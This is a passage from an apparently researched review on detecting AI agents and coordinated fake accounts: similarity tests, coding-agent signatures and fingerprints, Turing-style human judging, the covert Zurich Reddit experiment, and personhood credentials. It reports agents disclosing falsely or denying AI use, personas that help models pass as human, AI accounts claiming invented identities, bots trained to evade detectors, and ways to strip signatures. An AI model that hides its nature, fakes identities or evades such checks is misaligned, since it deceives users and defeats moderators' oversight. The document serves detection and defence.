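The main objection to this approach is that real people coordinate too. A fan club that agrees to post a hashtag at eight o'clock will use the same words at the same time and repost its own members, much as a botnet would. Schroeder and colleagues concede that grassroots activity is often bursty and hard to distinguish from a swarm, and that attackers could train swarms to imitate it. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) warns that not all coordination is manipulation. *Israel-Hamas War on X* describes its clusters only as potential "campaigns or factions".

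Accounts run by different operators can also post identical text. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found at least one sign of shared control in 13.7% of the Moltbook agents it examined (3,734 of 27,270). In the largest cluster, 136 agents posted exactly the same text a total of 2,411 times. But the text was a command for creating a cryptocurrency token, so unrelated owners who wanted the token would have posted it too.

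These tests can wrongly flag some political groups more often than others. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set the test for similar meaning to catch 80% of the channels in one of their quiet campaigns, and it wrongly flagged 16.6% of ordinary channels. The rate was 27% for channels aligned with Iran, 2% for Palestinian and Arab channels, and zero for Israeli ones. The test for shared words had a different bias. It flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the war with Iran, although there were only eight of them. Channels that repeat the same news agencies or official sources are especially likely to look coordinated. In the simulated version of Telegram, some ordinary channels that had only picked up the campaign's claims were also especially likely to look coordinated.

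One of several replies to the objection is to estimate chance overlap better, as Silva and colleagues do, so that popular items and busy accounts don't look suspicious. Their estimate doesn't account for topics or communities, though, and they acknowledge that some of the remaining overlap may reflect shared interests. It therefore helps rule out coincidences, but is much less useful for telling a fan club from a set of accounts run by one operator.

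Tests are more convincing when they use traces that a genuine group would have no reason to leave. Pacheco and colleagues found six Twitter accounts that passed seven usernames among themselves, including @ProTrumpMvmt and @AntiTrumpMvmt. The accounts appeared to be raising money from both sides. A test based on political content might have put them in opposing camps, and shared enthusiasm can't explain why they swapped usernames. This approach works only when operators leave such an obvious trace.

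Investigators can also treat a cluster as a lead to check rather than proof that one operator runs the accounts. Pacheco and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious clusters by hand, and Antonakaki and Ioannidis want human review and separate error rates for each community.

Finally, a platform can prohibit deception instead of coordination. Meta's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour requires false identities, so a fan club of real people doesn't meet it however closely its members work together. This rule is fairer, but similarity scores can't show whether an identity is false, so the platform needs other evidence, such as sign-up records. The rule is also hard to apply to what Olejnik and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", in which real people post AI-written messages from a central source. Their accounts would look similar even though each belongs to a different person.

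### One agent with one account

These tests cannot find a lone agent with a single account, because there is no second account to compare it with. As far as anyone knows, MJ Rathbun and Kai Gritun were both agents of this kind. A lone agent might still resemble other agents that use the same model or framework, but that would be evidence of shared software rather than a shared operator.

These tests can miss small groups of accounts. The invented developers in the AI Security Institute's test backed the same pull request, the kind of mutual support these tests look for. But Silva and colleagues' method ignores an account unless it has at least ten relevant posts and has used at least ten items that at least ten accounts have in common. A few new accounts arguing on one pull request would probably never meet those thresholds, and a maintainer reading the discussion would have a better chance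 of noticing them.

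## Studies that identify agent-written code contributions

A lone agent that submits code leaves a fuller record than one that writes forum posts. Every commit includes an author name, an email address, a time, a message and the exact lines added and removed. A pull request adds a title, a description and the name of the branch, the separate line of development that holds the proposed change. Researchers have used these records to count and classify millions of contributions from coding agents (LLM agents built for programming). Nearly all the contributions they could identify came from commercial tools that label their work by default, so it is unclear how much of this research applies to agents that don't.

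### Signatures and habits

Some traces are signatures, which a tool adds to show that it was involved. Others are habits, such as writing long commit messages. A behavioural fingerprint is a set of habits distinctive enough to identify a tool.

| Trace | Example | How to get rid of it |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Devin opens pull requests as "devin-ai-integration[bot]" | Run the agent from a personal account |
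| Branch name | Copilot's branches start with "copilot/" | Rename the branch |
| Line in a commit message | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | Change a setting or delete the line |
| Configuration file | CLAUDE.md, which guides Claude Code in a project | Leave the file out of the repository |
| Habit | Copilot usually opens a pull request with a commit called "Initial plan" | Change how the agent works or writes |

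In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) catalogued signatures for more than 30 tools. One signature, Claude Code's email address as co-author, matched about 2.7 million commits in a GitHub search in October 2025. They expect such lists to go out of date quickly, so they keep theirs in a repository that other researchers can update.

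A signature can be strong evidence that an agent wrote a contribution, but it may be missing or false. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text and that Cursor lets users turn its signature off. In the editor Visual Studio Code, the default for crediting Copilot changed in three consecutive releases. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) describes agents running on GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek that signed their work as "Claude" when told to disclose AI use. Some agents ticked a box stating that no AI was involved.

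Agent signatures can also be missing when nobody is hiding anything. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof for which language models wrote all the code. Only 788 of the project's 2,778 commits (28.4%) bear an agent's name. Early in the project, agents ran on the researchers' own machines and used whatever name the machine was set up with. Anyone identifying agents by signature alone would have attributed the other 1,990 commits to humans.

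### How much agent activity signatures reveal

Most studies of coding agents start from the AIDev dataset, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*. It contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code) made in 116,211 repositories up to August 2025. A smaller set of 33,596 pull requests, from repositories with more than 100 stars, includes the reviews and commits.

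The AIDev dataset identifies agent-written pull requests by their signatures. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), Copilot and Devin use their own bot accounts, while the other three agents open pull requests through the account of the developer who launched them. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) explains that the dataset's builders therefore also searched for branch names and co-author lines. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports a later signature search that found about 2.8 million agent-authored pull requests.

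A much wider search shows that the number of agent commits found depends heavily on which traces researchers look for. In *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched World of Code, an archive of more than 180 million repositories, for bot accounts, signatures in commit messages, tags that some developers add to their author names, and configuration files. Searching for Claude Code's bot account alone found 28,154 commits by late 2025. Adding commit-message signatures raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many.

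Pull requests and commits also give nearly opposite pictures of which agents are common:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Khosravani and Mockus attribute this to how the tools are used. Codex's work mostly arrives in pull requests that maintainers "squash" into a single commit, which erases the signature. Claude Code usually commits directly. A search of pull requests alone would miss 79% of the repositories where the commit search found Claude Code.

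The researchers checked 495 matches by hand. In the latest data, all 92 bot-account matches were correct, along with about 91% of commit-message matches and 87% of author-name matches. Some of the incorrect author-name matches were people named Claude. These checks measure precision. Recall is unknown because nobody has a complete list of agent commits to compare with, so the totals are minimums.

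In the 315,426 census projects with at least one identified agent commit, agents' share of commits, excluding those by conventional bots, rose from 1.6% in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. The share across all projects must be lower, since this calculation leaves out projects without an identified agent commit.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, searched 349,156 pull requests that changed the configuration of servers and cloud services for agent signatures that a maintainer could easily overlook. In 10,779, the account or the pull request itself identified an agent. Another 27,842, which they call "silent", looked ordinary but had an agent's signature on at least one commit. Silent contributions outnumbered openly marked ones by 2.6 to 1. They are still partly disclosed, because anyone who opened the commits could find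 the signature. An agent's pull request with no signature anywhere would be among the 199,343 labelled human.

Contributors may have a reason not to disclose that they used an agent. Within the same repositories, maintainers accepted openly marked agent pull requests 10.4 percentage points less often than human ones, and undisclosed agent pull requests 4.0 points less often. Barrak and colleagues suggest that visible agents may attract closer scrutiny or work with less human oversight, but their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

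### Telling coding agents apart

Signatures are easy to lose, but an agent's habits might still identify it. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) tested whether habits reveal which agent made a pull request, using 33,580 pull requests from AIDev's smaller set. A program turned each one into 41 numbers describing its commit messages, its description, the size and spread of its changes, and the code itself. A classifier that combines many small decision trees then learned to predict the agent from these numbers.

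The study reports its results as F1 scores, which are high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For Claude Code, precision was 82% and recall 57%, so F1 was 0.67. The average F1 over all five agents, weighted by each agent's number of pull requests, was 0.97. Codex, the easiest to recognise, supplied 65% of the pull requests.

This result is often less useful than it sounds, because the data contained no human contributions. The classifier would have to assign a person's pull request to one of the five agents. The paper recommends the model for flagging likely AI-generated pull requests but never tested that use.

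One of the fingerprints was also misleading. The study identified multi-line commit messages as Codex's most distinctive feature and concluded that Codex wrote more detailed messages than the others. Later the same year, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found that Codex stands out because its messages are unusually short. The earlier method measured how useful a feature was for telling agents apart, but not whether an agent scored high or low on it. Signatures had also distorted the feature, since a co-author line turns a one-line message into a multi-line one. Removing signatures reduced Devin's share of multi-line messages from 84% to 28%.

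### Telling coding agents from people

AgenTag, the detector in the later study, adds 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human. It first deletes co-author lines, links to AI tools, standard templates and the tools' names. It then converts each pull request into a long list of numbers and learns to place pull requests by the same kind of author close together. It gives each new pull request the label of the closest group.

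AgenTag, tested on equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, reached an F1 of 0.85 using only the title and description, and 0.89 when commit messages, code and behaviour were added. Using code alone, it reached 0.65. Agents evidently differ from people more in how they describe a change than in the change itself, which helps maintainers because they see the description first.

In AIDev, human pull requests came from more popular repositories than agent pull requests did, so the detector might have learned to recognise popular projects. Ghaleb checked this by using only repositories that contained both human and agent pull requests, and by testing on repositories absent from training. The text-only score fell to 0.81, so project differences explain at most a small part of the result.

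Horikawa and colleagues set a harder test by judging single commits, many of which come with only a few words of text. They collected 7.8 million commits from 1,226 established repositories and used signatures to label those made by Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google Jules. They then hid the signatures from the detectors. In the test data, they kept agents' commits at their actual share, 5.9%.

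The best detector had an AUC of 0.86, but only 33% of the commits it flagged carried an agent label. About 59 of every 1,000 commits belonged to agents. The detector flagged about 88 of every 1,000, of which 29 were agents' and 59 were labelled human, so its F1 for agents was about 0.40. Its F1 is 0.92 when averaged over agents and humans and weighted by class size, because it classifies most of the human commits correctly.

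AgenTag would probably have much the same problem. Its F1 of 0.89 on balanced data corresponds roughly to catching 89% of agents and wrongly flagging 11% of humans. If agents made 5.9% of pull requests, about 34% of its flags would be correct. Both studies suggest using such scores to choose which contributions to read first. That level of accuracy is good enough for this purpose, but not for accusing anyone.

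### One fingerprint in detail

The length and detail of a commit message can serve as a fingerprint of a coding agent, though this fingerprint can fail. A person who fixes a memory leak might write only "Fix memory leak". A Claude Code message quoted in the AgenTag study began "Fix memory leak: remove global paste listener" and then listed the individual changes in bullet points. In the typical repository that Horikawa and colleagues examined, the median Claude Code message was 73 words and the median human message was 10.

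Medians don't show how much the two groups overlap. For that, the study uses a statistic called Cliff's delta, the probability that an agent's message is longer than a person's minus the probability that it is shorter. For Claude Code it was 0.69 in the typical repository. If ties count as half, the probability that a random Claude Code message is longer than a random human one is:

(1 + 0.69) / 2 ≈ 0.85

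A single word count therefore ranks the pair correctly about 85% of the time, which is remarkably good for such a simple measure.

Agents tend to make larger changes, and larger changes often come with longer messages. A detector that used only the number of words in the message, lines changed and files changed had an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as the 0.792 of a detector with 32 features.

The researchers then compared each agent commit with human commits of similar size and message length from the same repository and month. The 32-feature detector's AUC dropped from 0.79 to 0.54 for Claude Code, which is close to guessing, and from 0.82 to 0.69 for Copilot. The detector would flag a person who explains every change at length as Claude Code, and it might miss Claude Code when it has been instructed to keep its messages short.

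Human commits are also becoming more like those of agents. Their messages in these repositories grew longer between 2020 and 2026, perhaps partly because some people now use AI to write them. Detectors were better at telling agent commits from human commits made in 2023 and 2024 than from current ones.

### Agents without signatures

Ghaleb concludes that undisclosed AI authorship is detectable from a pull request's text. The evidence is indirect, because both AgenTag and the commit study used examples of agent work that researchers could already identify. Testing a detector with the signatures hidden is different from finding an agent whose operator removed its signature, because that operator may also shorten the messages or edit the code. Horikawa and colleagues acknowledge this difference.

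Some agents are harder to identify without explicit signatures, such as a co-author line, than others. AIDev identified Copilot's pull requests by its account but Claude Code's by the co-author line, which also appeared in all 458 Claude Code pull requests in the AgenTag data. A version of AgenTag trained to tell the agents apart had an F1 score of 0.72 for Claude Code with signatures and 0.45 without them, while its score for Copilot hardly changed.

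The human examples are also unreliable. Researchers usually count a contribution as human if it lacks recognised signatures, as *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) does. AIDev's human label was even looser, and Ghaleb found that 334 of the 6,618 "human" pull requests (5.0%) openly credited an AI tool, a count that misses any undisclosed use.

To look for more, Ghaleb examined the human pull requests that AgenTag rated most likely to be an agent's. Among those with a probability above 90%, 39% credited an AI tool, nearly eight times the overall rate. AgenTag didn't have access to these credits, so the higher rate is good evidence that its scores reflect AI involvement. Of the 40 highest-scoring pull requests, 14 disclosed AI use, another 16 had a structure typical of agents, and 10 were inconclusive. The inconclusive ones might come from undisclosed agents or from people who write tidy descriptions.

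Mislabelled examples could make detectors look less accurate than they are. The commits labelled human include any agent commits that lacked a signature, so some of the 59 supposedly wrong flags in every 1,000 commits may be correct. Training on mislabelled examples could also teach a detector to treat some agents' habits as human. Horikawa and colleagues don't know in which direction the labelling errors skew the results, and plan to manually inspect high-scoring commits labelled human.

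A maintainer may also meet an agent that the detector never trained on. The commit study tested this by leaving out one agent at a time, along with every repository where it appeared:

| Agent left out of training | Its commits in the test | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.70 | 0.5% | 7% |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.71 | 25% | 5% |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.90 | 55% | 7% |
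| Google Jules | 313 | 0.92 | 55% | 2% |
| Devin | 75 | 0.89 | 71% | 2% |

The detector caught only one in 200 of Claude Code's commits with a threshold chosen on the other agents. The better results in the last three rows rest on few commits, and the training data for those rows consisted largely of Claude Code's long messages. A detector that had only learned to spot long messages would do well on any other wordy agent.

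AgenTag can flag a pull request as coming from an unfamiliar agent, with an AUC of 0.84, and can learn to recognise a new agent from ten labelled examples, which is useful for keeping up with new products. But the AUC comes from a test that contained only agents, so it doesn't show whether AgenTag could tell an unfamiliar agent from an unfamiliar person.

An agent's fingerprint can change even when the product's name stays the same. A detector trained on commits from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot the next month, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August. The researchers suspect a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch, because fewer commits contained its "Initial plan" line in the months when the detector performed poorly. Retraining on newer data improved detection of Claude Code but did not clearly improve detection of Copilot. Retraining also requires new labelled examples,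 and commits from undisclosed agents aren't labelled.

According to Ghaleb's first study, evading such a detector would take sophisticated knowledge of the features it relied on. AgenTag also says that an agent's style is hard to change without making its messages less useful, but acknowledges that an instruction in a project file to write plainly, like a human, could be enough. Evasion through such an instruction seems more realistic for an agent such as MJ Rathbun, whose operator had already given it a file describing its personality. Neither study tested such an instruction or included agents built with OpenClaw.

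### Who directed the work

Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the tool that wrote the code. A developer might ask Claude Code to fix a bug, test the result and submit it. A scheduled agent might choose the same bug on its own, have Claude Code write the same fix and submit it without human review. The two commits could be identical, but the first has a person accountable for it and the second may not.

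This difference matters to some projects. According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), projects may allow AI help but prohibit autonomous agents. Starship, a tool for customising the command line, bans contributions from any "unsupervised autonomous agent operating in an automated loop". A project that enforced such a rule with a perfect Claude Code detector would flag both fixes.

A bot account doesn't show that an agent worked unsupervised either. In an example from Li and colleagues, Copilot works on an issue assigned to it, opens a pull request and revises the code after a human reviewer comments. The account discloses that the contributor is a machine, but a person supervises at least part of the work. In the infrastructure study, maintainers accepted 87% of pull requests in which a developer submitted Copilot's commits and 70% of those that Copilot opened itself. Barrak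 and colleagues caution that developers may choose Copilot's better work to submit, so the gap doesn't measure the value of supervision.

Sometimes a maintainer and a contributor disagree about whether AI wrote a contribution, and examining the code can't settle the question. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said AI had provided only autocompletion. None of the commits had an agent's signature.

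An account's wider activity might reveal more about autonomy than any single contribution. Kai Gritun's pull requests, for example, stood out only for their total number, but the fingerprinting studies score each pull request or commit separately. Code records would also lack much of the evidence that exposed the agent on Fedora's bug tracker.

Large counts of AI-assisted commits can also be misleading, because one person may have made most of them. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) found a project in which half of the commits made in 2026 disclosed AI use, but one maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. A reader who saw only the total might think that many contributors were using AI, or that many agents were contributing to the project.

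Case reports sometimes include an operator's statement or an agent's instructions, which give some evidence of what the operator wanted. Repository studies lack this evidence, but they can measure activity on a scale that no collection of incidents could. Khosravani and Mockus counted more than 320,000 agent commits a month at the peak, but their data can't show how many came from agents that had chosen the project themselves.

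## Experiments on whether people can recognise AI accounts

The agents on software projects were discovered mostly because a person noticed something. In experiments, researchers know which accounts are machines, so they can measure how many agents people miss and how many humans people wrongly suspect.

### Five minutes with a stranger

Most experiments are versions of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text messages with a person and a machine and decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 284 students and online workers and analysed 1,023 five-minute games. They told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. They also gave some models the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

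| Machine | Judged human without the persona | Judged human with the persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 36% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 38% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 21% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | Not tested |

In a Turing test run by Jones and Bergen, adding a few lines of character description to GPT-4.5's prompt doubled how often judges picked it over the real person, to nearly three times in four. The judges weren't simply guessing, since they usually recognised the 1960s chatbot ELIZA as a machine. Jones and Bergen chose this persona after trying out five prompts. Someone running an AI account could do the same, and an OpenClaw agent already has a file for its character description.

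More recent tests had similar results but were small. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed a Turing test completed by 36 people in Finland. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), 17 people and 19 models held group discussions and judged which of the others were human, and some models still passed. In a much larger game from 2023, over 1.5 million players each spent two minutes with either a person or a bot. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that players facing a bot identified it correctly 60% of the time.

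Wellyanto and colleagues tried the harder task of imitating a particular person to people who knew that person. Their system drew on ten years of an author's private messages. The author's friends and colleagues picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, a result that can't be distinguished from guessing with so few rounds. This is a little worrying for cases like Fedora's, where an agent used an existing contributor's account, but a larger study could easily find that friends do better than chance.

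### Group chats without a warning

*Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (Yan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 786 people worked in three-member text chats on a task, such as ranking survival items or writing a story. Some of the teammates were AI agents, but participants, unlike judges in a Turing test, were not told this beforehand. The researchers asked them only afterwards whether each teammate was human or AI.

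Participants identified 31.7% of the AI teammates and mistook 27.6% of the human teammates for AI. Of their 462 accusations, 217 (47%) were correct. Picking teammates at random would have been right almost as often, since 44% of all teammates were AI. No group of participants stood out as skilled at spotting AI, and people who knew more about AI did no better.

The chats did contain usable clues, but people mostly looked at the wrong ones:

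| Feature of a teammate's messages | Effect on people's guesses | Actual link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fast replies | More likely to say AI | None in groups with two humans and one AI; AI teammates tended to be slower across all groups |
| Chatty, conversational style | Less likely to say AI | Strong sign of AI |
| Positive tone | No clear effect | Sign of AI |
| Varied vocabulary | No clear effect | Sign of AI |
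| Few function words, such as "the" and "of" | No clear effect | Strong sign of AI |

Participants took chattiness as a sign of the wrong kind of account. When they explained their suspicions, they also mentioned repetition, a scripted feel and disagreement, so a blunt person who answers quickly could be mistaken for a bot.

A statistical model using such features identified the AI in 95% of the groups that had exactly one, even without timing data. But the model had been trained on other chats with agents of the same design, a weakness that also inflated TRACE-Bot's scores. The result shows that these agents left detectable traces, but agents with different instructions might leave different ones.

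Jones and Bergen's judges also relied heavily on style, most often citing the partner's writing (a typo, for example) or the flow of the conversation. Their verdicts were more accurate when they cited gaps in the partner's knowledge or how directly the partner handled questions. One judge correctly reasoned that a partner who didn't know something "any AI should know" was human. Small talk was the most common approach, but questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Judges did best when they said something bizarre to see the reaction or gave a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", but few did either.

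### Suspicion over four days

Longer discussions might give people more evidence for recognising an AI. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026, *AI-human hybrid conversations*) ran nine forum threads over four days, in which 221 students discussed topics such as Friendsgiving and football. Some threads had only humans, some had a generic AI participant and some had AI participants with personas. Afterwards the students said whether they thought anyone in their discussion was an AI.

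| Thread | Students who suspected an AI |
|---|---|
| Humans only | 61% |
| Generic AI | 66% |
| AI with a persona | 64% |

People often suspected that an AI was present, but their suspicion was almost unrelated to whether one was. Giving the AI a persona made no visible difference to people's suspicion, although it greatly changed the AI's writing. Agents with a persona used "I" or "my" in 94% of their comments, compared with 7% for generic agents.

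Reply speed might have worked as a clue. In the human-only threads, nobody received a reply within five minutes, so a very quick answer there would have been good grounds for suspicion. It would not be in live chat, where people normally answer quickly.

The experiment tests long acquaintance less well than its four-day length suggests, because students wrote roughly two comments each and most had left by the time a slow reply arrived. The survey questions were also about the thread as a whole, so the results don't show how many students would have accused a particular classmate.

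### Five days of hunting for bots

In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) studied people who were actively looking for bots. Their data came from an experiment on DartPost, a test site that resembles Twitter. Of the 225 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, only 86 took an active part, 32 of them every day. The recruits were an unusual group, as 84% were men, 71% were aged 25 to 34, and 97% reported a bachelor's or master's degree.

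Each day for five days, participants were supposed to use the site for at least 30 minutes and then list the accounts they suspected. They could earn a bonus for accuracy but never learned whether they had been right.

The site also had 80 bots in four campaigns, which promoted views on COVID-19 policy, a wealth tax, Medicare and genetically modified food. Each campaign was run by software trained with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a program for actions that work. The software earned rewards for gaining human followers and shifting opinion, and lost rewards when the site's detector suspended a bot. At each step it could make a bot post with a chosen sentiment, follow someone, like a post or wait.

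These bots had learned to evade software rather than people, and they weren't LLM agents with a biography and a memory. The results therefore show more about how well people notice odd behaviour than about whether they can tell that a persona is fake.

Participants reported 77 accounts at least once, 42 of them bots and 35 real people. They never reported the other 38 bots. The published scores imply that 31 of the 35 people were active participants, so over a third of all active participants were reported as bots.

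Pooling reports helped identify bots. Of the accounts with one report, 47% were bots, compared with 63% of those with two and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had exactly four. Requiring more reports also meant missing more bots, and a threshold of three caught only a third of them.

La Gatta and colleagues got a better balance between false accusations and missed bots by giving more weight to accurate reporters. Based on the published rates, this cleared 11 of the wrongly accused people but missed one more bot. However, they measured each reporter's accuracy on the same accounts they used for the test, which probably makes the method look better than it is. A platform would first have to check a sample of each user's past reports.

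| Method | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one human report | 57.5% | 52.5% | 58.4% |
| Human reports weighted by reporter | 67.2% | 51.3% | 64.5% |
| Most accurate existing detector | 56.4% | 60.0% | 55.8% |
| Most accurate single detector after retraining | 73.9% | 70.8% | 71.9% |
| Most accurate combination of retrained detectors | 83.1% | 67.5% | 77.7% |
| The same method with human reports added | 87.1% | 67.5% | 79.5% |

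The weighted crowd was more accurate than any detector not trained on accounts from this site. Retraining the detectors on some of those accounts reversed the result, but the training data then included examples from the same four campaigns, which a platform would have only after catching some of the bots.

Adding people to the retrained detectors raised precision by four points but caught no more bots. The gain in accuracy amounts to about three more accounts classified correctly. La Gatta and colleagues report their best F1, 0.801, for a different way of combining people and detectors, but the precision and recall printed beside it give an F1 of only 0.74. People and detectors also rarely agreed on which accounts were bots. The researchers take this to mean that people and detectors pick up different signals, which is plausible, but they would also disagree often if both were inaccurate.

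The paper describes the human test as covering all 305 accounts, but its accuracy figures fit a smaller set that was nearly half bots, with 80 bots and 86 active participants.

Participants didn't improve over the five days, perhaps because they got no feedback. Those who had liked or followed more bots were better at spotting them, but they had also met more bots to report. According to the paper, people over 35 did better, and those with a master's degree did far worse than those without. The education result is weak evidence, because the scores by education imply a much lower overall average than the scores by gender do.

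### Four months on r/changemyview

In the longest test, from November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without its users' knowledge. The forum has almost four million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and a poster who is persuaded awards a "delta".

The researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes a largely automated process. Software assigned each suitable post at random to one of three treatments:

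- a model saw only the post
- a model also saw the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from up to 100 earlier posts and comments
- a model trained on comments that had won deltas wrote the reply.

The software produced 16 candidate replies, and a model chose between them in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the winner for harmful content, and the account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The first two treatments won deltas about 17% and 18% of the time and the third 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary comments. These rates exclude posts that were later deleted, which made up more than half of the 1,061.

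Sources differ on how many comments the Reddit experiment involved. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed a released archive of 1,532 comments from 33 accounts, while The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700. By Jaidka and Ahmed's count, the accounts claimed an identity or personal experience in 43% of the archived comments. Their personas included a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

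No user exposed the accounts. The researchers revealed the experiment themselves in a message to the moderators on 17 March 2025. The moderators filed an ethics complaint, waited for the university's answer and told the forum on 26 April. In their announcement, *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025), they pointed out that the forum bans undisclosed AI and said they would have refused permission. They also reported that the researchers switched to personalised arguments without first consulting the ethics commission.

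The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, calling the risks minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Reddit suspended the remaining accounts. Its chief lawyer said the company hadn't known about the experiment and was preparing formal legal demands, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. By then the university was saying the results would not be published.

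According to the draft, users "never raised concerns that AI might have generated the comments". This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody had asked them to look for bots. The forum's rules may also have kept people quiet. The moderators explained that discussing the fake accounts under their announcement wouldn't break Rule 3, so an accusation in an ordinary thread might well have broken it. The researchers couldn't see private doubts and may not have seen reports to moderators. The archived comments were also spread over 1,515 threads, so few readers would have seen the same account often.

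Reddit had already removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service. The CMV Mod Team listed 13 that were still active, so if the archive's 33 accounts are the full set, about 20 were no longer active. Reddit hadn't known about the experiment, so it presumably removed them for another reason, such as spam-like behaviour.

The comments may also have been easier to recognise together than one at a time. Jaidka and Ahmed found that half of them were between 200 and 256 words long and that three-quarters cited an outside source. In earlier samples of human arguments from the forum, most comments made no claim to authority. However, a language model did the labelling, and the human samples came from different threads.

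### What changes for a moderator

Agents are probably much rarer on most forums than in these experiments. If 1% of accounts were agents and a moderator made errors at the same rates as Yan and colleagues' participants, only about one accusation in 87 would be correct. Even among the weighted reports from DartPost, about 2% would be correct.

Moderators and maintainers have better evidence than a chat partner has. They can read an account's whole history, as Adam Williamson did at Fedora, and check its conduct against the project's rules. They also know what newcomers to their project usually do. None of these experiments tested experienced moderators, so it is unknown how much this helps. Checking also takes time, and a volunteer with a long queue can't spend an afternoon investigating every newcomer.

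User reports could help decide which accounts to investigate. Two or three reports are a better reason to investigate than one, but only if they are independent, because an operator with many accounts could use them all to report the same human.

A maintainer can also ask an account whether it is an AI. Jones and Bergen told their models to pass as human, but many operators give no such instruction, and MJ Rathbun admitted to being an AI when someone on GitHub asked. A denial, however, is very weak evidence that the account is human.

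## Proving that an account has a person or a known agent behind it

Detectors, similarity tests and human judges all rely on an account's behavior, which its operator can change. A site can instead ask for proof that a person is behind the account, or that a particular agent is. The proof can be a cryptographic signature, which a model can't produce without the right key, however well it imitates human writing.

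*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig et al., 2024) bases its case for proving that a person is behind an account on AI's inability to pass as a person offline or break advanced cryptography. Many of the checks that sites currently use rely on neither limit. One operator can collect many phone numbers, email addresses and virtual payment cards, and AI can fake a selfie with a driving licence.

### How a personhood credential works

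A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a distinct human being, which need not reveal who. In outline:

1. An issuer, such as a government or a company, checks that an applicant is a real person who hasn't already had a credential from it. It can inspect a passport, scan an iris or rely on people it already trusts to vouch for the applicant.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer approves the public key by signing it or adding it to a list of valid keys. The secret key stays on the phone.
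3. When the person joins a site, the phone proves that its secret key matches one of the approved public keys, without revealing which. This is a zero-knowledge proof, a way of showing that a statement is true without giving away anything else.
4. The phone also calculates a number called a nullifier from the secret key and the site's identity. The site stores this number.

The nullifier is what limits each person to one account. In a toy version, the forum has the number 5, a wiki has the number 7, and everyone's secret key is a number from 1 to 22. The nullifier is the remainder after dividing by 23:

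nullifier = (site number)^(secret key) mod 23

| Person | Secret key | Nullifier at the forum | Nullifier at the wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Ben | 9 | 11 | 15 |

Alice's phone produces the same nullifier, 8, every time she tries to join the forum, so the forum can refuse her a second account without knowing her name. She can't make up a different number, because the phone also has to prove that it calculated the nullifier from an approved key. The wiki receives a 4, and comparing records with the forum wouldn't show that 4 and 8 belong to the same person. Anyone could find Alice's key in this small example by trying all 22 possibilities, but real systems use numbers far too large to search.

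A site can also allow each person several accounts by counting how often a credential has been used there. Nullifiers make bans harder to evade too. The agent in the AI Security Institute's test considered returning under a new name, but on a site with nullifiers it would have needed somebody else's credential.

Adler and colleagues favour having several issuers, each giving a person at most one credential, so that no single institution controls who counts as a person online. This slightly loosens the limit on how many accounts one person can open. If a forum accepted credentials from four issuers, one person could open four accounts, and an operator who wanted 1,000 would need credentials from at least 250 people.

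### World ID and human checks on platforms

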